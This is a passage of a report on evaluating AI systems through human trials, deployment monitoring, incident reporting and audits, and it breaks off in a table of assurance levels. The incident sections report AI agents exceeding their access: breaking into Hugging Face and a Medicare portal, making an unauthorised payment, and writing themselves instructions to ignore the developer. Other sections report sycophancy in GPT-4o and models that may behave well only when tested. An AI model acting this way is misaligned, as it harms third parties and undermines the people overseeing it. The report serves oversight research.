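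The participants were not ill, and someone in real pain might pay closer attention or panic. The models date from 2024. Current ones are far more capable and may be better at asking about missing symptoms, so the percentages are probably out of date. Bean and colleagues leave open whether better models will help users more or only widen the gap between how well models do alone and how well people do with their help, and more exam questions could not settle this.

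### Novices in a biology laboratory

The gap between a model's knowledge and its user's success also matters for dangerous uses. Leading models outperform experts on several biology benchmarks, raising fears that they could help an untrained person make a biological weapon. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea in a real laboratory.

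The researchers recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. Participants worked alone on five tasks that together imitate producing a virus from its genetic sequence, using harmless materials. They received safety training but no scientific instructions. Of the participants, 77 were randomly assigned to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with some of the usual safety filters switched off. The other 76 had only the internet.

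The preregistered main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) did so. The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If 6.6% of novices succeed with the internet alone, that interval is compatible with anything from under 2% to about 17% succeeding with AI.

Other results suggest that the models helped somewhat. In the AI group, 68.8% of people grew cells to the required standard, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference just short of statistical significance. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap was larger (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. That comparison is less reliable, because leaving out people who dropped out can undo the balance created by random assignment. The AI group also got further through the tasks, with more people completing 21 of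 the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

In an unplanned analysis combining all five tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (interval 0.74 to 2.62). Modest help is therefore more likely than none, and a fivefold improvement on a typical task is very unlikely, at least for people like the participants using models from mid-2025.

Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because manual skills are easier to learn by watching someone. Over the weeks, people with AI came to think it helped them less, while people without it grew more convinced that it would have helped.

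### How many people a trial needs

A trial's power is the chance that it will produce a statistically significant result if there is a real effect of a given size. Researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups with true success rates *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub>, the number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / (*p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>)²

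The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Suppose AI raises novices' success rate from 5% to 15%. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0475 + 0.1275) / 0.01, or about 137 people per group, and a slightly more careful version gives 140. A trial therefore needs about 280 people in total to have an 80% chance of detecting a tripling. Detecting a rise from 5% to 10% takes about 435 people per group.

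Hong and colleagues did a calculation like this before they started. From pilot work, they expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks, and 75 people per group would have been plenty to detect a gap that wide. But the tasks turned out to be much harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds, which would have raised the success rate from 6.6% to about 12%. Its non-significant result therefore can't show that the models had no effect.

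Many trials are smaller. *RCTs & Human Uplift Studies* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026), led by researchers at RAND, is based on interviews with 16 people who had run uplift studies. The median study had 110 participants. A study of that size, split into two equal groups, would have only about a 40% chance of detecting a rise from 5% to 15%.

*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) proposes a stricter significance level for new claims, 0.5% instead of 5%, which would raise the requirement in the same example from 140 to about 240 people per group. This would reduce false alarms, but missing a danger may be worse than a false alarm.

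*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), a report on a pilot study, argues that uplift studies should give up formal significance tests and instead describe in detail how AI changes what people do, because regulators don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer. Detailed description can show where novices get stuck, but a study with only a few volunteers can't show how often AI gets them past that point. Recording each step, as Hong and colleagues did, is a good compromise because it provides more information than a pass or fail from the same number of people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, recommends that developers at least state what a small study had the statistical power to detect.

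### Experienced software developers

A trial can also get more evidence from a few people by randomizing their tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, did this with 16 experienced open-source developers and reported the result in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025).

The developers listed 246 real tasks from large projects they had worked on for five years on average. They forecast how long each task would take with and without AI, and then a simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI on it. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models.

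The study measured how long developers took to finish tasks they had defined before the toss. Earlier studies had counted lines of code or completed changes. Both counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code or lead people to split their work into smaller pieces.

The developers took 19% longer to complete tasks when they could use AI, with an interval from 2% to 39%. They had forecast that AI would cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. Economics experts had predicted a cut of 39%, and machine learning experts a cut of 38%. Errors this large are a good reason not to accept users' own estimates in place of a trial.

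Screen recordings showed that developers using AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it writing prompts, waiting and checking the output. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, because these developers knew their projects so well that AI had less to add. The times were also self-reported, and only 16 developers took part.

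METR started a follow-up in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the ten developers who returned from the first trial (interval from 38% less to 9% more), and 4% less for the 47 new developers (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, and METR considers the figures unreliable.

The design had stopped working because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and METR had made this worse by cutting the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks that they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided any task that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. The trial therefore missed many of the tasks on which AI would have helped most, and probably underestimated the benefit. METR thinks AI probably sped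 developers up more in early 2026 than in early 2025, but can't say by how much. The 19% slowdown is a finding about early-2025 tools and shouldn't be used to judge current ones.

Estimates since then have mostly relied on other kinds of data. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. From this, Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, calculated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Kwa assumed that lines of code are as good and as concise as they used to be, and others at METR disagree with the conclusion. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on programming with AI, cites records from 22,000 developers in which individual gains persisted, but bugs and time spent reviewing code grew several times faster. Neither dataset has a randomized control group, so other changes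 at these companies could explain part of the figures.

### What can distort the result

The follow-up shows that random assignment doesn't protect a trial from every problem. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) collects practices from psychology, economics, biology and other fields that may help with internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity is the degree to which the difference between the groups comes from the AI system, so it is reduced if the control group secretly uses a chatbot. Using students in place of practising lawyers reduces external validity.

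The people Paskov and colleagues interviewed had encountered most of these problems in their own studies. The table shows how some of the problems affected the biology trial.

| Problem | Likely effect | In the biology trial |
|---|---|---|
| The control group uses AI anyway | The effect looks smaller than it is | The researchers blocked AI on the study's devices. Four of 76 people admitted to occasional use, and leaving them out changed no conclusion. |
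| The model changes during the study | The result describes a mixture of models | Participants received two new models partway through. |
| Participants know which group they are in | Their expectations may affect their effort | The researchers could not prevent this, but the staff who assessed the samples did not know who was in which group. |
| Participants are unskilled with AI | The result may understate what practised users could do | Everyone had four hours of training, but 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image for the models to examine. |
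| The tasks cover only part of the real activity | The result may not apply to the whole | Nobody had to obtain materials or set up a laboratory. |

A long study in a normal workplace is more realistic than an afternoon in a laboratory, but it gives participants more chances to share tips with the control group and gives the developer more time to update the model. Researchers can ask the developer to keep one version available throughout. At the end, they can also let participants admit to breaking the rules without losing their pay.

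One interviewee complained that developers' reports often don't say whether study participants had a day or a week for the task, or whether they took a multiple-choice exam or wrote a detailed plan. Without that information, nobody can repeat the study or judge where its result applies.

### Cost, ethics and speed

Trials are slower and more expensive than benchmarks, but the time and money they require vary widely. The biology trial took more than 22,000 hours of participants' time in a fully equipped laboratory. The Oxford researchers paid their participants £2.25 each, about £3,000 in total, which is a small expense for any company that plans to offer medical advice to the public.

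Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, suggest saving money by testing in three tiers: benchmarks for basic screening, simulated users for quick design changes, and real people for systems close to release. They also propose shared platforms, so that each team doesn't have to build its own. The simulated patients in the Oxford trial give reason to be cautious about the middle tier, and Kulveit and colleagues accept that simulated users can't replace real ones in the final assessment.

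The ethical objection is most serious for dangerous skills, because a realistic trial might teach people to do what it is meant to help prevent. An ethics board approved the biology trial, the researchers used harmless materials and kept the tasks separate, and advisers on biology and national security reviewed the paper before publication. Such precautions make a trial less realistic. Because the tasks were separate, the trial could not show whether a novice could carry them out as one continuous process. In medicine, the Oxford researchers used written scenarios so that bad advice couldn't harm a patient, and they recommend moving to more realistic conditions only once models do well in such tests.

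Models also change faster than researchers can publish. The Oxford paper came out 16 months after its last participant finished, and repeating a trial on a new model means recruiting new people. The staggered releases that many companies already plan offer a partial solution. If some customers get a new system a month before others for reasons unrelated to their skill or interest, researchers can compare the two groups at little extra cost. Findings about behaviour may also stay true for longer than the percentages do. For example, people will probably go on leaving out symptoms they don't know are important, whichever model they use.

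The comparison can also go out of date. Suppose each generation of models raises success by 10% over the previous one, and researchers always give the control group the previous generation. Every trial would show a small effect, although five generations together would have raised success by 61%. Researchers can avoid this by also comparing each new model with a fixed baseline, such as the internet without AI.

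### Novices and determined attackers

Seven of the 16 studies that Paskov and colleagues discussed were about worst-case misuse, but researchers can't recruit real attackers. They use students or professionals instead, who have different motives and stop when the session ends. One interviewee expected a complete beginner to gain little from AI at first and much more after six months of practice.

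Trials with novices can test whether AI lets someone with no training do skilled work, but they can't show what a patient, well-funded group could do. Hong and colleagues say that their results may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case. A developer deciding whether a model has crossed a danger threshold would therefore also need evidence from skilled people who have time to learn what the model can do. Each trial also covers only one way of causing harm, and finding no effect there doesn't rule out the others.

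### How rare these experiments are

By December 2023, fewer than 6% of generative AI evaluations took account of how people interact with it, according to a count cited in *Toward an evaluation science for generative AI systems* (Weidinger, Raji and colleagues, 2025). The share was somewhat higher in Weidinger and Isaac's collection from the same year. Researchers who did involve people often used them for red-teaming, as *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (2024) points out, so they learned little about ordinary users.

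Nobody seems to have published a comparable count since, though trials have clearly become more common. The Center for Global Development, a research institute, reports that AI appears increasingly in the registries where economists record planned trials. Those studies mostly examine AI's economic and social effects, so they can't show how often developers test the safety of their systems with people. Official guidance still concentrates on automated tests. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers only evaluations in which software grades a model's responses.

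In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) asked 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics why research with people remains uncommon in their field, and interviewed 17 of them. Most agreed that it is valuable, but they lacked time, money and access to participants. Technical researchers tended to value it less than others and worked less often with people from other disciplines. The sample came largely from one conference, and people who cared about the subject were probably more likely to answer. Researchers in general may therefore be less interested in running such studies.

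## Observing systems in use

Participants in a trial work on tasks researchers chose, and most trials end within hours or weeks. After release, people bring their own problems to a system and may use it for years.

By observing a system in use, a company can learn how often a failure happens among real requests. A benchmark might show that a pharmacy chatbot gets one in 50 children's doses wrong, but it can't show whether parents ask about doses ten times a day or ten thousand.

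Customers will find uses that nobody planned for, such as asking about medicine for a sick dog. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how people had come to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. The company had seen much less of this a year earlier and had not made it a main focus.

Some harms build up over weeks. Someone with frequent headaches might ask a chatbot every day whether it's safe to take a painkiller. Each answer could be right for that day, even though taking painkillers that often can cause more headaches. An evaluator who looked at one conversation at a time would find nothing wrong.

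Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a NIST report, draw on three workshops and 87 papers to divide monitoring into six categories:

| Category | What the pharmacy might check |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the chatbot still gives correct doses after an update |
| Operations | Whether it still answers promptly on a busy Monday |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand its replies |
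| Security | Whether anyone is tricking it into revealing other people's prescriptions |
| Compliance | Whether it follows the law on medical advice |
| Large-scale impacts | Whether people who need a pharmacist have stopped consulting one |

The workshops drew about 200 outside experts and staff from more than ten federal agencies. Participants agreed on the need for monitoring but had few standards to follow, and one said it was "often unclear what exactly to monitor and how". Human factors took up a larger share of the discussion than of the published papers. Rao and colleagues read this as a sign that researchers may have neglected the topic.

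### Finding patterns without reading conversations

The obvious way to learn how people use a chatbot is to read what they write to it. But customers may tell a pharmacy chatbot about an illness they have hidden from their families. In 2024 Anthropic introduced Clio, a tool for studying how people use its Claude models without having staff read individual conversations. It works roughly as follows:

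1. A model summarises each conversation and leaves out names and other identifying details.
2. A program groups summaries with similar meanings.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group.
4. The tool removes groups that are too small, because a small group might identify someone.
5. Analysts look through the remaining groups and their sizes.

The method is well suited to finding unforeseen uses because nobody has to decide in advance what to look for. The pharmacy might discover that 1% of conversations are about medicine for pets without reading any of the conversations.

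Removing small groups protects privacy but hides rare problems. If 40 customers in a million asked about the same dangerous combination of drugs, their conversations might disappear from the results or end up in a broad group about side effects. Rao and colleagues note that Clio's developers call this a trade-off between privacy and granularity. The developers also warn that patterns in one company's data may not hold for another's. In later work, some researchers, including a team that studied ChatGPT, publish aggregated findings, while others build tools that work only inside a company and rely on its other privacy safeguards.

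Knowing what people talk about doesn't show whether the replies were good. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how OpenAI looks for bad replies that its tests didn't anticipate. AI judges search past ChatGPT conversations for ones in which the user's mood got worse. They then check whether ChatGPT did something wrong that might have caused the change, and group the problems they find. In one conversation, a user made an ambiguous request for a spreadsheet command, and ChatGPT wrote one that deleted entire rows. The mistake became clear only when the user ran the command and complained of losing all their data.

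ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's rules for its models' behaviour in conversations where the mood worsened. Those conversations are a good place to look for problems, but counting only the problems found there would miss many others. If the mood worsened in 5,000 of 100,000 conversations, and ChatGPT broke a rule in 2% of those and 1% of the rest, the 5,000 would contain 100 violations and the other 95,000 would contain 950. A search limited to the 5,000 would therefore find at most a tenth of the violations.

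Sheahan also tested the judges on a mix of real conversations and red-teaming, labeled by human experts. More capable models were better at finding real problems without raising false alarms. But OpenAI had included a higher share of problem cases than real traffic contains, so the test could not show how common the problems are, and Sheahan doesn't give an overall failure rate.

To estimate a rate, a company has to check a random sample that includes conversations the judge considered harmless. Suppose the pharmacy chatbot has a million conversations in a month and the judge flags 10,000. Pharmacists read random samples from both groups and find harmful advice in 100 of 500 flagged conversations and two of 2,000 unflagged ones. The company can then estimate about 2,000 harmful conversations among those flagged and 990 among the rest, or 0.3% of all conversations. The estimate of 990 is very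 uncertain, because two cases in 2,000 are compatible with anything from about 120 to 3,600 in the unflagged group.

Producing this estimate also reduced users' privacy, since pharmacists had to read 2,500 conversations. A company can limit such reviews to customers who have agreed to them, as OpenAI does by using only conversations whose users' settings allow it. But the people who refuse may be the ones with the most sensitive questions, in which case the sample would not represent everyone.

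### Building tests from real traffic

Developers can also use real conversations to improve the tests they run before their next release. Weidinger and colleagues point to Clio and to WildBench, a benchmark of tasks from real users, as promising examples. They imagine a model that writes working code that users often misunderstand and misapply. Monitoring would reveal the problem, and the developer could add a test of how easy the code is to read.

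Singapore AISI's *How should evaluators test AI systems (as opposed to models)?* (2026) recommends that evaluators compare any artificial test questions they write with logs from real users. This would help with the mismatch Kaur measured between benchmark prompts and ordinary messages, but it can't account for people missing from the logs, such as customers who tried the chatbot once and gave up. The developer also has to keep the conversations used for this comparison out of its training data to avoid contamination.

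### Releasing a system in stages

Logs from a single version don't show whether an update made things better or worse. If harmful advice becomes more common in January, the cause may be the new model or an increase in medical questions during flu season. A company can separate the two with an A/B test, which gives the update to a random group of customers while the others keep the old version. The company extends the update to more customers if the first group's results are no worse, and otherwise withdraws it before most customers have seen it.

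This is the same design as a randomized trial, but with real customers and often far more of them. The larger groups make rare harms easier to detect. Suppose an update doubles the share of customers seriously harmed from one in 10,000 to two in 10,000. By the formula for trials, the company would need about 235,000 customers in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. Few pharmacies have that many, but the largest AI developers could recruit them from a tiny fraction of their users.

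They would still have to measure the right outcome, as OpenAI learned in April 2025.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic: its replies aimed to please users at the expense of honesty or good sense. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first statement on the episode.

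A week after the release, OpenAI published a longer account of what its checks had found:

| Check before release | What it covered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Automated evaluations | Mathematics, coding, conversation and personality, among other things | Generally good |
| A/B test with a small number of users | Ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the update |
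| Conversations with expert testers | Whether the model felt helpful and respectful | Some testers thought it "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | Nothing, because the release process had no such test | None |

OpenAI's safety tests couldn't fill the gap, because they mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide. Its staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the expert testers didn't name it as a problem. Some were more worried about changes in tone and style. OpenAI had to choose, and it trusted the good numbers over the testers' vague unease.

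The A/B test was badly suited to detecting sycophancy. OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training signals, and it suspects that this weakened the main signal that had kept sycophancy in check. It then judged the update partly by the same kind of ratings. A model trained to win approval will do well on a measure of approval, whether or not it helps users. Testing with ten times as many users would probably have narrowed the confidence interval but led to the same wrong conclusion.

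The ratings were also immediate. In its first statement, which *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025) quotes on the company's forum, OpenAI admitted that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Someone who enjoys hearing that they should quit their job may feel differently a month later. Sheahan's method might also miss such conversations, because flattered users have little reason to get upset.

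By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could tell from early use and feedback that something was wrong. It changed the model's instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. By observing the system in use, OpenAI found within days a problem that earlier tests had missed, but only after the update had reached ChatGPT's general users.

OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, get feedback from volunteers on some updates before releasing them more widely, and announce even small changes. It also promised to block a release over problems with a model's behaviour, even when the evidence comes from testers' impressions and the A/B test looks good. That last promise matters most because testers' impressions were the only warning OpenAI had. But OpenAI's account doesn't give the size of the A/B test or the share of replies that were sycophantic, so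 outsiders can't tell how common the fault was.

### Reporting incidents

An incident report describes a single event in which a system caused harm or could have done so. Drug regulators have long collected such reports about side effects. For an AI incident to enter a database, someone has to notice the harm, realise that an AI system contributed to it, and know where to report it. The people who run the database then have to decide whether the event meets their criteria for inclusion.

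Cases go unreported or unrecorded at every step. A customer who takes an overdose on the pharmacy chatbot's advice may well complain, but one who wastes £30 on a useless remedy probably won't connect the slow recovery with the chatbot. The public databases also use different criteria, and a workshop participant told Rao and colleagues that their contents depend heavily on news coverage. In a typical entry, OECD's *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* (2026), an AI system classified an event from press reports. Other users can learn about a kind of failure from such an entry, but news stories can't show how many people gave the model similar access and lost nothing.

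Developers know about many events that never reach the press. OpenAI started a public page listing misbehaviour by its own AI agents after models it was evaluating broke into part of Hugging Face's systems in July 2026. Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* that the page listed 19 cases by 16 October. In one, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and made an unauthorised payment. In another, a model bypassed the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of data on hospital beds.

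Most of the 19 cases happened in May or June, but OpenAI didn't discover or disclose them until months later. OpenAI may have searched the records from those months more thoroughly, so the count doesn't prove that its agents behaved worst then. The dates are also uncertain, since Forlini puts the earliest case in January, while Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe one from the previous October.

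In September OpenAI also introduced a disclosure procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and OpenAI says it will publish straightforward ones within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, usually involving other organisations, will take longer. These deadlines are useful, but they don't shorten the time it takes to notice a case. The four cases OpenAI added in October all happened in June, but it didn't know about three of them until August or September.

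The procedure is also voluntary. Earlier in September, outside researchers revealed that OpenAI's agents had left about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned German wiki for software developers. OpenAI then acknowledged that it had not publicly disclosed this, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Fortune (2026) that existing American transparency laws would not cover such events and that voluntary disclosure "has its limits".

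### The Medicare portal

An Australian case shows what takes up the time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs it from emails and text messages that the government released to parliament.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 19 June | An internal OpenAI agent, researching medical spending, breaks into a statistics portal of Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, and retrieves non-public data |
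| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team documents the breach after reviewing past agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a government address that takes security tips from the public |
| 11 September | Government staff see the email, almost 36 hours later |
| 15 September | They confirm the weakness in the portal |

OpenAI took 54 days to document the breach and another 29 to tell anyone in the Australian government. The Prime Minister's office learned of it nine days after the email. OpenAI reported no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

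Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the government plans a dedicated regulator that could penalise AI companies for failing to report cybersecurity incidents "rapidly". That would address the 29-day delay in reporting, but to shorten the 54-day delay in detection, the law would also have to require companies to monitor their agents closely enough to notice incidents.

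### The missing denominator

Suppose the pharmacy chatbot's customers send in 40 reports of harmful advice. The number of reports depends on how much people use the system, how often it causes harm and how much of that harm they report:

reports = uses × harm rate × share of harms reported

The same 40 reports could therefore mean very different things:

| Uses | If people report every harm | If they report one harm in a hundred |
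|---|---|---|
| One million | 40 harms, or one in 25,000 uses | 4,000 harms, or one in 250 uses |
| One billion | 40 harms, or one in 25 million uses | 4,000 harms, or one in 250,000 uses |

The highest of these rates is 100,000 times the lowest, so a company that publishes only the number 40 tells its customers almost nothing about their risk.

A system with fewer reported harms can have caused more harm. For example, two chatbots might each be used a million times. The first has a prominent button for reporting problems, and its users report one harm in ten. The second hides its complaints form, and its users report one in a hundred. If the first receives 200 reports and the second 40, the first has caused about 2,000 harms and the second about 4,000. Ranking companies by their published incidents would therefore penalize those that look hardest for harms and disclose the most. A rise in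 reports from one year to the next is just as ambiguous, because a widely publicized incident may prompt people to report problems they would previously have ignored.

OpenAI's 19 cases don't give a meaningful rate either. The review that uncovered the Medicare breach covered "billions" of runs in which OpenAI was training or evaluating agents. A rate based on that total would look reassuringly low, partly because many of those runs may have given the agent no opportunity to break into anything. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what share of the misbehaviour the review caught.

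Cases also vary in how many incidents they cover. One of the 19 covered 27 examples OpenAI found of a model writing instructions to itself to ignore its developer's messages. The wiki episode, with its thousands of posts, would also count as one case.

The runs also differ from ordinary use. All six cases that OpenAI published on 16 September arose in training or evaluation, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*. These cases therefore don't show how often a paying customer's agent misbehaves.

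### Control of the data

The companies that hold most of the missing numbers also have the most to lose from publishing them. Even these companies have incomplete information. A developer may not know how a bank uses its model unless the bank monitors that use and shares what it learns, and the bank can't see how the developer trained the model. An employer's monitoring also misses employees' use of chatbots through personal accounts.

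Companies have legitimate reasons to withhold raw logs. Rao and colleagues point out that logs may contain personal data that a company can't legally share without consent, and that promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Removing names doesn't always make users anonymous, because the times and details in an incident report could help someone work out who the user was.

Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding totals than for withholding the conversations themselves. A developer could publish the number of conversations in a month, how many it checked and how it chose them, how many failures it found, and how often its judge was wrong. None of this would expose an individual user. Readers would still have to trust the figures unless an outside assessor had enough access to check them.

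### Harms too severe to wait for

Observation can only detect harms that have already happened. That is acceptable for a chatbot that nags its users, but not for one that might help someone make a biological weapon. Releasing a system to 1% of users first reduces the number of people who could misuse it, but one person may be enough to cause such harm. Observation also fails when the developer has no records of use, such as when people download a model and run it on their own computers.

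For such harms, the evidence has to come before release. Weidinger and colleagues argue that measuring real-world performance doesn't mean waiting for harm to occur, since developers can fix problems more cheaply and thoroughly when they find them early.

Monitoring can still help if it detects failed attempts as well as completed harms. Before the OpenAI agent broke into the Medicare portal, it had tried and failed to get non-public data from another Australian agency. Detecting that first attempt as it happened might have prevented the breach.

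## Audits with inside access

OpenAI found the Medicare breach by reviewing its own agents' past runs, and outsiders have only the company's account of how thorough that review was. An independent auditor with access to the same records could check that account.

Auditors start from a claim and look for evidence that it is true. Suppose the pharmacy says that a pharmacist reads every flagged conversation within a day. Red-teamers can provoke the chatbot into giving bad advice, but they can't see whether anyone reads the conversation afterwards. An auditor could draw 100 flagged conversations at random from the company's records and compare the time of each flag with the time of the review. If a pharmacist had read all 100 within a day, the 95% upper bound on the share read late or not at all would be about 3%, by the rule of three.

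That bound holds only if the auditor draws the sample. If the company picked the 100 conversations, the result would show only that the company could find 100 good examples. The bound also depends on the timestamps being unaltered, which the auditor may have no way to check.

### Claims, internal use and decisions

In its February 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research and development. METR (2026) reviewed this argument using non-public material and concluded that the evidence in the report did not support it. Anthropic had relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the sample was too small and the questions too coarse, and noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

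METR still agreed that the risk was very low, because it had other evidence, including its own tests of the model. No test of the model could have revealed the miscounted answer, however. The review didn't change the verdict, but it showed readers how much weight to give Anthropic's reasoning.

Testing a finished model also misses what happens earlier, and outside evaluators have often received only the final version, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that a developer may use a model internally long before release, and that tests of the final version could not have caught the break-in at Hugging Face. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every internal use and how staff respond to alerts.

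An auditor may also examine a company's decisions. The public knows that testers had doubts about the sycophantic update to GPT-4o only because OpenAI chose to disclose them. An auditor with access to the release records could have checked who saw the testers' comments and why OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable metrics.

### How audits differ from red-teaming and impact assessments

An impact assessment is a structured attempt to predict whom a system will affect, and how, before an organisation decides whether to use it. Environmental planners do this when they consider what a dam would do to a valley before anyone builds it. The pharmacy would list the people its chatbot might help or harm, consult some of them, estimate how likely and serious each effect is, and compare the chatbot with alternatives such as a telephone line. It would then decide whether to go ahead and with which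 precautions.

| | Red-team exercise | Impact assessment | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Can someone make the chatbot do harm? | Whom might it help or harm, and should the company launch it? | Does the company do what it says, and is that good enough by the stated criteria? |
| Who does the work | Testers from inside or outside the company | Usually the company itself | Someone independent of the company |
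| Main evidence | Outputs the testers elicited | Predictions and consultation | Records, interviews and tests |
| Possible finding | A tester posing as a doctor gets help with forging a prescription | Customers who read little English may misunderstand doses | Nobody tested the filter that the company promised |

An impact assessment's predictions may be wrong, and the company may forget its precautions after launch. An auditor can check for both problems by comparing the assessment with what happened.

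Auditors can also use red-teaming to test a company's safeguards. After three weeks of such testing, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI has since said in *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) that it now monitors every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) for models at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

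### Forms of access

What an evaluator can find out depends on what the company opens up:

- Black-box access means sending prompts and reading the replies, sometimes with the safety filters off.
- White-box access means examining the network itself, including its weights and its internal activity as it produces a reply.
- Access to training means seeing the data, the rewards and the intermediate versions of the model, called checkpoints.
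- Organisational access means reading logs, policies and records of decisions, and talking to staff.

These forms of access are hard to rank by depth because each can miss what another reveals. An evaluator with a complete copy of the weights still couldn't tell whether anyone at the company reads the monitoring alerts, and interviewing the whole safety team may not reveal what the network computes. Apollo Research (2026) argues that outside evaluators increasingly need white-box access because a model that can detect a test might behave well only during the test.

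An embedded evaluator works inside a developer with access comparable to an employee's. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, published in September 2026 by the AI governance research institute GovAI, argues that this arrangement allows deeper and more flexible assessments and better protects the company. The company can keep its secrets on its own machines instead of sending them to an outside laboratory.

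### A proposal for auditing leading developers

Eight months earlier, *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) had proposed a complete system of audits for "frontier" AI, meaning models and systems no more than a year behind the best. The paper defines frontier AI auditing as rigorous third-party verification of a developer's safety and security claims, together with an evaluation of the developer's systems and practices against relevant standards. Both parts rely on deep, secure access to non-public information.

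Brundage and colleagues warn mainly against "abstraction errors", in which an evaluator examines a single component and draws a conclusion about the whole organisation. Suppose a developer's public chatbot passes every test, while its engineers give a newer model unmonitored internet access. An evaluator who tested only the chatbot and called the company safe would be wrong, even if every measurement was right. Brundage and colleagues think that risk arises from the interaction of digital systems, computing hardware and the way a company governs them, so auditors collectively have to cover all three.

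The proposal has eight principles:

- Scope of risks: audits should cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour, the security of models and data, and social effects such as addiction to AI.
- Organisational perspective: auditors should look at the company's practices as a whole as well as at its models.
- Levels of assurance: every audit should state how much confidence its conclusions deserve.
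- Access: it should be deep enough for the auditor to reach a conclusion and secure enough for the company to agree.
- Continuous monitoring: a conclusion should lapse when the assumptions behind it stop being true.
- Independent experts: auditors should disclose financial ties, work on standard terms, and wait before moving between audit and industry jobs.
- Rigor: auditors should be able to set their own metrics and criteria instead of only checking the company's.
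- Clarity: reports should follow a standard structure, and the company's board should see the full version even if the public gets a redacted one.

The principle of continuous monitoring differs most from yearly accounting audits. Brundage and colleagues warn that a finding about an AI system can become misleading within days or weeks, because developers keep adjusting models and users keep changing how they use them. They suggest periodic reviews of slow-moving matters such as safety culture, extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident, and automatic checks on whatever changes daily.

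To express how much confidence an audit deserves, they propose four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs.

| Level | What the auditor sees | What the auditor may conclude | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
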